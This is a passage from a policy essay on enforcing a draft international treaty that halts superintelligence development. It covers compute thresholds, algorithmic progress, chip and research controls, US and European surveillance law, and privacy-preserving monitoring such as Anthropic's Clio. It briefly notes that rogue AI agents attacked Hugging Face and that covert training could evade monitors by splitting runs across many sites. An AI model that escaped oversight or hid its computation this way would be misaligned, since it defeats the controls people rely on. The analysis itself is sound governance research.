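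The duty to share everything also conflicts with the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The draft would give them anonymous reporting channels, asylum, and a promise that officials would reveal their identity only when strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would receive the report, and the details might be enough to identify the engineer.

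### Why small data centres are hard to exempt

A large training run can be split across several data centres, as Google did with some of its Gemini models, according to MIRI's earlier study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A state that wanted to hide a run on 100,000 chips could divide it among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and could afford to do so even if it cost 30 percent more. The sites' power use would not stand out, since roughly 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most of them do work unrelated to AI.

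If operators could pool gaming computers in the same way, inspectors would have a reason to look inside homes. The study warns that this would raise major privacy problems, but says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice any very large pool. It lists loss of privacy as a drawback of monitoring, but says the risks from dangerous AI will probably outweigh such drawbacks in most cases. If officials adopted that view, privacy would seldom limit what they could monitor.

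Inspectors could spare some owners a closer inspection by restricting the connection between a group of 128 chips and outside machines, while letting the chips communicate quickly with each other. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run, because joint training requires heavy data traffic between machines. Nobody would need to read what the chips were computing. Inspectors would have to visit the site to install and check the restriction, which is practical for a data centre but not for millions of homes.

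### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes *C* FLOP today and that better methods divide this number by *g* each year. After *t* years, the same capability takes *C*/*g*^*t*. The time until the requirement has fallen a hundredfold is therefore

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*).

This is 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2.6 years if it is 6, and 1.7 years if it is 16. Over that time, a cluster limit that fell at the same rate would drop a hundredfold, from 16 H100s to 0.16 of one. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would fall from a research cluster to roughly one home computer.

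The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 months). A hundredfold fall would take 2.8 years if the halving time were 5 months and 7.8 years if it were 14.

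Newer models suggest a faster decline. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure the yearly drop in the training compute other developers needed to reach a given score. The median drop was 16-fold per year. The author judged that some capability levels deserved more weight, which raised the figure to 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

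*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300, so a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 48 years to 10 months. The data are poor because companies often keep their training compute secret and because models can do well on popular tests without being equally good at real work. The post also acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author may have overestimated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

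Part of the improvement comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. The Epoch AI post mentions a small model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the stronger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. Under a halt, developers could still train on text from existing models, but no stronger models would appear, so progress might slow.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods might have reduced the compute requirement only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved in the same period. A cluster of 16 H100s, which counts as small under the treaty, can do that much computation in about a second, so the limited gain at 10^16 FLOP doesn't show that such clusters pose little danger. At 10^23 FLOP, the paper's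 results imply that better methods cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 2.2 each year, but this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

### From universities to homes

Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones. In a simple version of this distribution, halving the limit doubles the number of owners above it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 owners have more than 16 H100s. If inspectors lowered the limit each year to keep the same capability out of reach, the number of owners would grow as follows:

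| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Limit after one year | Owners after one year | Time to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 5.3 H100s | 30,000 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Illustrative middle value | 2.7 H100s | 60,000 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.6 H100s | 100,000 | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | MIRI's median | 1.0 H100 | 160,000 | 1.7 years |

After a hundredfold fall, the formula gives a million owners, but it no longer works because ordinary home computers would be over the limit. The real number would jump to hundreds of millions.

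The detector's flags would become less accurate long before then. If 10 of the original 10,000 owners were cheating, about half of the flags from the imaginary cloud provider's detector would be right. If there were still only 10 cheaters among a million owners, only about 1 in 100 flags would be right.

A fixed limit avoids this growth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends compute thresholds partly because they can target powerful systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. But a fixed limit misses more dangers every year. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that recent progress may already allow high-risk systems with less compute than people had believed. The MIRI draft would burden some of these smaller users from the start, since a well-funded university laboratory may own about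 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues do not want the limit to fall so far that monitoring covers consumer computers. They doubt that such monitoring is possible, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable." A government that agrees must either tolerate the spread of a dangerous capability or keep the limit from having to fall that far.

Monitoring only the largest clusters would still give some warning. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), better methods give more people access to existing capabilities, but also let the owners of the largest clusters reach new ones first. If the largest developer has 100 times as much compute as a small company and both use the same methods, the company will reach a new capability ln(100)/ln(*g*) years after the developer does, which is again between 1.7 and 4.2 years for the rates above. Inspectors could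 use that time to learn which capabilities smaller clusters would soon have.

The treaty would remove much of this warning because it would ban the large training runs in which new capabilities normally appear first. Its technical body would instead test models trained below the ban's threshold to see whether they were improving. A covert project that used a new method might still develop capabilities that those tests had not yet found.

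### Controlling chip production

Governments could try to limit the supply of chips instead of looking for everyone who owns them, because a few companies dominate production. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one type of machine needed to produce them. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and the executive council could cap yearly production.

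The measure would intrude little on individuals' privacy, because inspectors would deal with a small number of factories and large buyers. But it would limit who can use AI. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy the chips, and the draft allows for devices that would let the council, made up of two governments, switch chips off remotely. The council could therefore decide whether a company or university anywhere in the coalition had the machines it needed.

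Production controls also do nothing about chips already in use. By the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Controls on new chips would slow the growth in the number of untracked chips, but existing ones would become more useful as better training methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

### Restricting research

To slow the improvement itself, the draft would therefore restrict research on chip manufacturing, better AI chips, training outside monitored facilities, and training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A treaty body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal.

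If the restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.1, a hundredfold fall would take 48 years instead of 4.2. Home computers could then stay outside the treaty for decades. In effect, the draft protects the privacy of hundreds of millions of computer owners by restricting the freedom of far fewer researchers.

The number of researchers affected would depend on whom officials chose to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Millions have at least basic technical knowledge. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the treaty body could track where they worked. A researcher who had legally published a paper on one of these topics before the treaty might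 have to explain a new job to a foreign government. A representative of the researcher's own country could attend the interview, which might prevent mistreatment but might also discourage honest answers.

The draft cites American precedents for secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. A 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it. Until 1996 the United States also treated cryptographic techniques as military goods, which held back their use by private companies. These techniques now protect ordinary payments and messages, so the precedent also shows what a society can lose by restricting research.

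AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design because the same training methods serve harmless and dangerous purposes. Better ways of selecting training data might improve a medical model and also bring a more general one closer to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, though keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the executive council's approval. A change like this could make a student's thesis illegal halfway through. The treaty would probably also discourage legal research, because many researchers would avoid any topic close to the restricted ones.

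The ban might also fail to stop the most important research, since one invention can be worth years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without attracting attention. A ban would be much more effective against large companies, whose employees want legal careers and could report violations. That is a reason to regulate companies' research before that of individual scholars, although the draft makes no exception for scholars.

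Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary because limits on compute alone would not stop progress.

### Using the delay to build defences

Governments could also accept that a capability will spread, and prepare in the meantime. This would intrude least on private life and let researchers keep publishing. But defenders might have only two to four years before a small company caught up with the largest developer.

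Scher and colleagues reply that some dangers favour the attacker. They mention biological weapons, and expect a period when AI can attack important computer systems that nobody has yet secured. They think defence against superintelligence would be hopeless. Their argument is strongest for superintelligence as they define it, since a society cannot test its defences against something able to destroy it. It is weaker for a model that finds flaws in software, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair those flaws first.

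The draft also assumes that a halt would come before anyone had trained a dangerous model. If people could already download such a model, controls on training would come too late. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then also have to monitor inference, which they describe as more invasive. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously require this, but that was before the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

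### Arguments over the draft

One objection is that 16 chips is far too low a limit. That many H100s would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the former American reporting rule. The limit is easier to defend if *g* is large. If *g* were 10, the same result would take only 10^24 FLOP after two years, and the cluster could complete the run in another two. But the draft also restricts research to keep *g* small. If those restrictions worked, governments could safely set a higher limit and leave university clusters unmonitored.

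Another objection is that countries outside the treaty could build superintelligence anyway. MIRI replies that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect such projects even if some countries didn't join. If that failed, the draft would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A false positive that led to an attack would do far more harm than one that led to an unnecessary inspection.

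Scher and colleagues also answer the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They admit that officials could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply is that the present course is more dangerous, because it might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people. This is persuasive only to those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and that somebody could control it, and the monitoring powers would exist even if those predictions were wrong.

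Supporters can point to a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. But signing it did not mean endorsing a 16-chip limit or a ban on publishing research.

The draft has no fixed end date. Members would review it every three years, but the whole executive council would have to agree to any fundamental change. China or the United States could therefore keep the restrictions on research in place even if every other member wanted to lift them, and a country that disagreed would have to give 12 months' notice to leave.

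## Bank reports, phone records and heat scans as precedents

The MIRI draft would rely on compulsory reports from chip owners and on intelligence agencies that intercept traffic. The United States has long used similar methods against other dangers. Banks have had to report some of their customers' transactions since the 1970s, and the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until 2015. Police have also used heat and electricity readings to look for indoor cannabis farms, which is probably the closest precedent for finding hidden computers.

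### How a bank reports a customer

The Bank Secrecy Act generally requires a bank to report cash deposits of more than $10,000. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the bank must also file a suspicious-activity report if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The process usually starts when software that compares transactions with expected patterns raises an alert. An employee investigates and either closes the alert or sends a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report.

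FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search these reports through FinCEN's tool.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. If that share applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. The institute represents large banks, which want lighter rules. The share of useful reports may be higher than 4 percent, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

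Banks have good reason to report too much. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, explains that federal law protects banks from civil liability for reporting a possible violation. A bank that fails to report can face a large fine, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. A cloud provider under similar rules would have the same reason to report any customer whose activity it could not easily explain.

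### What investigators do with the reports

Nobody seems to know what share of suspicious-activity reports investigators use. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. Sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most of the reports.

According to FinCEN's figures, about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, concerned people under investigation in five FBI programmes. Other agencies also use the reports, so the 0.4 percent is not an estimate of overall use.

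GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access only 5.4 percent of the 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023. The count is imprecise because an investigator may download a report without reading it, or read a summary without leaving an access record.

The reports look much more valuable to investigators. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent of new criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. Suspicious-activity reports accounted for 89.3 percent of these, so they started about one investigation in ten. In 88.6 percent of new cases, at least one filing concerned the main suspect. In Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, Guy Ficco, the head of IRS criminal investigations, calls the filings "essential puzzle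 pieces" for following money and building cases.

These percentages do not show how many cases would have failed without the reports. Two-thirds of the new IRS cases had a main suspect with a cash report, but many honest shops and restaurants have cash reports too. FinCEN links 5,957 FBI arrests and 2,795 convictions to the filings but does not estimate how many would have happened anyway. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the system, measures the reports' value by the share of IRS investigations that begin with a filing, and says it has fallen four years in a row. That measure leaves out filings that helped an investigation already under way.

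It also leaves out deterrence. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Some split a large sum into deposits below $10,000, which is itself a reason for a suspicious-activity report. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected splitting each year from 2019 to 2023. The cash rule therefore makes some criminals easier to detect even if nobody opens a cash report about them. It is hard to measure how many others give up or move their money elsewhere.

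A compute threshold might have a similar effect on customers who split their orders among many accounts.

Useful reporting can still be excessive. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of law enforcement agencies considered cash reports important, but 64 percent said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious-activity reports instead.

### Staff time, lost accounts and an ageing threshold

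The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion complying with the Act and related rules against money laundering. The institute estimates that each suspicious-activity report takes 21.41 hours of work, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At those rates, 4.8 million reports would take a year of full-time work by about 51,000 people on the institute's estimate, or about 4,800 on FinCEN's. The two estimates may cover different parts of the process.

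Some customers lose their accounts. The best available figure concerns cannabis businesses, which are legal in many states but illegal under federal law. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) states that about 13 percent of marijuana-related reports record that a bank ended its relationship with a customer. Roughly 80 percent note only that a transaction involved a cannabis business. The 13 percent figure is a poor guide to how often other customers lose their accounts, because few of them work in a trade that federal law prohibits.

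A mistaken report is hard to correct when it is secret, because the customer does not know it exists. For an AI company, losing a cloud provider could be as serious as losing a bank. A reporting law could reduce this harm by requiring the provider to give notice and a reason before closing an account, unless the delay would be dangerous.

The cash rule also shows how a fixed threshold can end up covering far more people than its designers expected. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A threshold of ten thousand chips could similarly cover more companies than intended if many more came to need that many. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower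 the threshold, so a compute law would need regular reviews that could move it in either direction.

### The NSA's phone records

The NSA's programme collected records first and looked for suspects afterwards. American phone companies gave the agency daily records of which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anybody said. The government cited section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as its legal authority. The public learned the details in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

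An analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was linked to terrorism before searching for it. The search could then extend three steps, to the number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. In its January 2014 report on the programme, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if every number has 75 new contacts, the third step reaches 75³ numbers, or about 420,000. Investigators who traced a rogue agent from machine to machine would also need a limit on the number of steps, because a trace from one hijacked computer could otherwise expose many unrelated users.

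The Board examined 12 cases that officials had presented as successes. It found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

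The programme sometimes provided further leads about known suspects or reassured officials that a foreign plot had no American connection. Rachel Brand, one of the Board's two dissenting members, argued that it could be worth keeping even if it had not yet been the key to stopping an attack. Her argument is fair for rare disasters, since a fire alarm can be worthwhile in a house that has never burned, but it makes the programme's value very hard to disprove and would justify almost any collection of records. The Board's majority concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it.

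A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the law did not authorise bulk collection. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, and bulk collection stopped that November. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain records within two steps of a particular suspect. The new system exposed fewer people, but in 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had received this way because some companies had sent records the NSA had no right to have. It suspended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The Board reported that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

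Banks offer a more encouraging example of leaving records with the institutions that hold them. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, law enforcement can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or transactions of people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests, which named 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses.

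A similar system could help after a rogue AI attack. If a victim's logs contained an account name or a payment detail, investigators could ask every cloud provider to check its records for a match. This would work only while providers kept the relevant records, and it would not find an agent that nobody had noticed. But the government would not have to hold records of everyone's computing.

### Heat from a house

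In 1992, federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing cannabis indoors requires strong lamps, which give off heat. Agents in a car across the street pointed a thermal imager at the building and found that part of it was much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills. The agents searched the home and found more than 100 plants.

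The legal question was whether the scan itself required a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant describes the search precisely.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal camera was a search, because the agents had used a device that was not in general public use to learn something they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. Thermal cameras are now cheap enough for many homeowners to buy, so a government might argue that the decision no longer applies to them. It would still have to overcome the Court's broader reasoning that all details of the home are protected, however trivial.

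A data centre has less protection than a home. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. It suggested that using more sophisticated equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. An infrared search for large industrial sites would probably be easier to defend than a scan of a residential street, but the Court has not settled whether it would require one.

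Heat can also lead police to suspect the wrong offence. In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit that they thought contained a cannabis farm. A police drone had detected a lot of heat, and officers had received reports of many visitors. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

### Naperville's smart meters

An electricity meter can reveal more than a heat scan because it keeps a record over time. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and installed smart meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 times a month, compared with once a month for an old meter. A group of residents sued, arguing that the pattern could show when people were at home and which appliances they used.

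In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin agreed that collecting these readings was a search. It rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily shared the data, because a household can hardly do without electricity and the city gave residents no real choice about the meters.

The court still allowed the collection because it considered the search reasonable. The city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, and had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easily available to law enforcement. The ruling therefore gives little support to a government that wants to use the same meters to search for hidden AI.

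For more than a decade, Sacramento's public electricity utility helped police search customers' consumption data for signs of cannabis growing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that challenged the practice in court, counted more than 33,000 tips about homes with supposedly high consumption. In November 2025 a California judge ruled that the programme violated a state privacy law, because the police had requested data on whole areas without evidence about particular residents. The utility had installed its meters for billing and managing the grid, and police use of the data was the kind of function creep the Naperville court had warned about.

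### Records that a company holds

American law gives less protection to records that a person has handed to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, helps explain why officials can read bank reports without a warrant.

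*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court decided that this was a search, mainly because location records reveal far more about a person's life than a few bank records do, and because people do not really choose to share them, since a phone is practically indispensable and creates them automatically.

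The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this reasoning to shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones near a place at a particular time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. Police then asked for two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

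The government argued that obtaining two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the location service. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. The second batch of data had shown trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. The majority thought people should not lose their protection every time they choose to use a service, since almost everything they do on a smartphone involves some such choice. The majority also compared the location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though they are stored on a company's servers.

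The Court left the warrant's validity to the appeals court, which must now decide whether each step of the search had probable cause and was described precisely enough. The warrant contained very little guidance on which users to examine more closely, and police had chosen for themselves. Officials can still use geofence searches if they have a reason that satisfies a judge.

| Record | Decision | Result |
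|---|---|---|
| Bank records | *Miller*, 1976 | Not a search |
| Dialled phone numbers | *Smith*, 1979 | Not a search |
| Heat from a home | *Kyllo*, 2001 | A search |
| Seven days of phone locations | *Carpenter*, 2018 | A search |
| Electricity readings every 15 minutes | *Naperville*, 2018 | A search, but reasonable for running the grid |
| Two hours of phone locations | *Chatrie*, 2026 | A search; validity of the warrant undecided |

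Jacobs reports in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* that Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, believes the latest decision "plants the seeds" for arguments that other forms of mass surveillance, such as networks of street cameras, also require a warrant. But the majority left *Miller* in place and again distinguished phone locations from bank records, so how courts treat a compute-monitoring law would probably depend on which of the two its records resembled more.

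Google has avoided the problem since July 2025 by storing location histories on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This protects innocent users better than a promise of restraint, but it removes evidence that could identify a robber. AI companies face the same trade-off when they decide how long to keep records of what their models do.

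### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government that interferes with privacy needs a clear law and a legitimate aim. The measure must help achieve that aim, go no further than strictly necessary, and not do harm out of proportion to its benefits. European courts begin with these requirements rather than with whether the customer gave the records to a company.

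The leading judgment is *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law requiring phone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications, though not the content, for between six months and two years. The Court accepted that such records could help investigators fight serious crime. But it objected that the law covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime. The law also set no clear limits on who could see the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.

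Evidence about results would matter more under this test than under the American third-party doctrine. A government that wanted to copy the NSA's programme would have to explain why following up particular suspects was not enough. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court allowed a government to order general retention of communications records for a limited time if it faced a genuine and serious threat to national security. An outbreak of self-replicating AI might qualify, but a permanent programme against a hypothetical danger would be much harder to justify.

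### A cloud customer with ten thousand chips

Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report the name, chip count and rental period of any customer who rents ten thousand advanced chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that customer would pay about $175 million a year.

An American court would probably compare this with a bank report. The provider needs the information to send a bill, and it reveals nothing about anyone's family, health or movements. Few people could claim to need ten thousand chips to take part in modern life. The Supreme Court also upheld reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). A Fourth Amendment challenge is unlikely to succeed under these precedents.

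The answer would change if the report included the customer's files or its users' conversations with a chatbot. Investigators would probably need a warrant for these, because they resemble the emails and documents that the Supreme Court used as examples of private material in 2026. The number of chips a customer rents might help justify a warrant, but it would rarely be probable cause on its own, because renting many chips is legal.

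Cloud providers have rights too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law that let inspectors examine a cloud provider's customer records at any time would need to give the provider that chance.

The report would also have a good chance of passing the European test, because it uses an objective criterion, affects very few customers and contains little information. The law would still need to limit how long officials keep the reports and what else they may use them for. A duty to report every customer who rents a single chip would be harder to defend, because nearly all of them would have no connection to the danger.

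### A house with an unusual load

Suppose electric utilities had to report homes whose power use suggests hidden computers. An H100 chip and its equipment draw roughly 1 kilowatt, so eight chips running constantly would use about 5,800 kilowatt-hours a month, more than six times as much as a typical American home.

A monthly total would make such a house stand out without showing when anybody slept or cooked. Some American courts have treated monthly totals much like bank records. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), a federal appeals court held that police did not need a warrant to obtain a suspect's power consumption records. Those officers already suspected a particular person, but under a duty to report every unusual home, the search would start with everybody, as it did in the Sacramento programme.

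The total would also be weak evidence, because cannabis lamps, a pottery kiln, a heated pool or a legal cryptocurrency mine could produce a similar bill. If one in a thousand of America's roughly 130 million households used that much power, utilities would report about 130,000 homes, and nearly all would have nothing to do with rogue AI. The reports would miss the smallest deployments, because one chip would add only about 720 kilowatt-hours a month, which an electric heater could also use.

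Readings every 15 minutes would help distinguish a computer that runs all night from a car that charges for a few hours. They would also reveal much more about the residents. The reasoning that justified Naperville's meters would not apply, because the purpose would be to find offenders. A law that forced a private utility to search the readings for the government would raise the same problem. In Europe, scanning every household's readings would probably fail the test of strict necessity, since most of the people affected would have no link to any offence.

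Police could still use electricity meter readings after finding other evidence. If the logs of an attacked server led to a particular house, a judge could issue a warrant for the house's detailed readings, and officers could check whether its power use matched the times of the attack. The utility would not need to report any other customers.

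## Clio and Apple's photo scanner: machines that read everything and report little

A warrant protects people by limiting whom the police may search. Limiting what an inspector can report can also protect them. A machine could then examine everyone's files or conversations and disclose only violations, much as a sniffer dog can check every bag at an airport without revealing what else is inside.

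Anthropic's Clio summarises what people discuss with the company's chatbot, Claude. Apple's photo scanner, which the company never released, would have looked for known images of child abuse on people's phones. A search for rogue AI could use similar methods, though neither company designed its system for that. Clio's methods could find agents that rely on a company's model, and Apple's could in principle find a forbidden model on a private machine.

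### The sniffer dog in American law

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents took an airline passenger's luggage and had a trained dog sniff it. The Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search, because the bag stayed closed and the dog could show only whether it contained drugs. The government still lost because the agents had held the luggage for 90 minutes. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a car police had stopped for speeding. The majority distinguished the dog from the thermal camera in *Kyllo* because the camera could reveal lawful activity inside a home, while the dog responded only to something nobody had a right to possess.

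Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the infallible dog is a legal fiction. He cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time, and after a false alert the police open an innocent person's bag. The majority's reasoning has limits even for dogs, since the Court decided in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that bringing a drug dog to the front door of a house was a search.

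The analogy fits a search for rogue AI much less well than it fits a scanner that recognises known images of child abuse. Possessing those images is a crime, but running an agent all night or asking a chatbot about computer security is legal, so a machine that flags such activity will often disclose lawful behaviour.

### Structured transparency and its five parts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for optimism about privacy. People once had little privacy from relatives and neighbours, and technology has generally given them more, but governments and companies have learned far more about everyone. Garfinkel suggests that new technology could also improve privacy from institutions, by letting an institution learn only the one fact it needs. The history is only mildly encouraging, because people gained privacy from neighbours without any powerful institution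 having to limit itself.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-wrote, develops the idea in detail. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. The paper divides structured transparency into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. The last column of the table below applies them to a machine that reads chatbot conversations.

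| Part | In a letter | In a machine that reads conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the text from the postal service | The people who run the machine cannot read the conversations |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can use a report to work out what a particular user wrote |
| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote the letter | The conversations are genuine and complete |
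| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the letter | Outsiders can confirm that the machine applied the announced test |
| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody can secretly change the test or the list of recipients |

Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. People who receive information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman the holder's address as well as their age. A trusted overseer can unbundle it, but then somebody has to oversee the overseer. They expect cryptography to help most with the last two problems, and some of the same tools appear in plans for confidential inspection of training runs. Flow governance still depends on laws and institutions, because cryptography cannot determine who should be allowed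 to change the rules.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies the use of Claude without having staff read millions of conversations. The system works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups called clusters.
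3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A Claude model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
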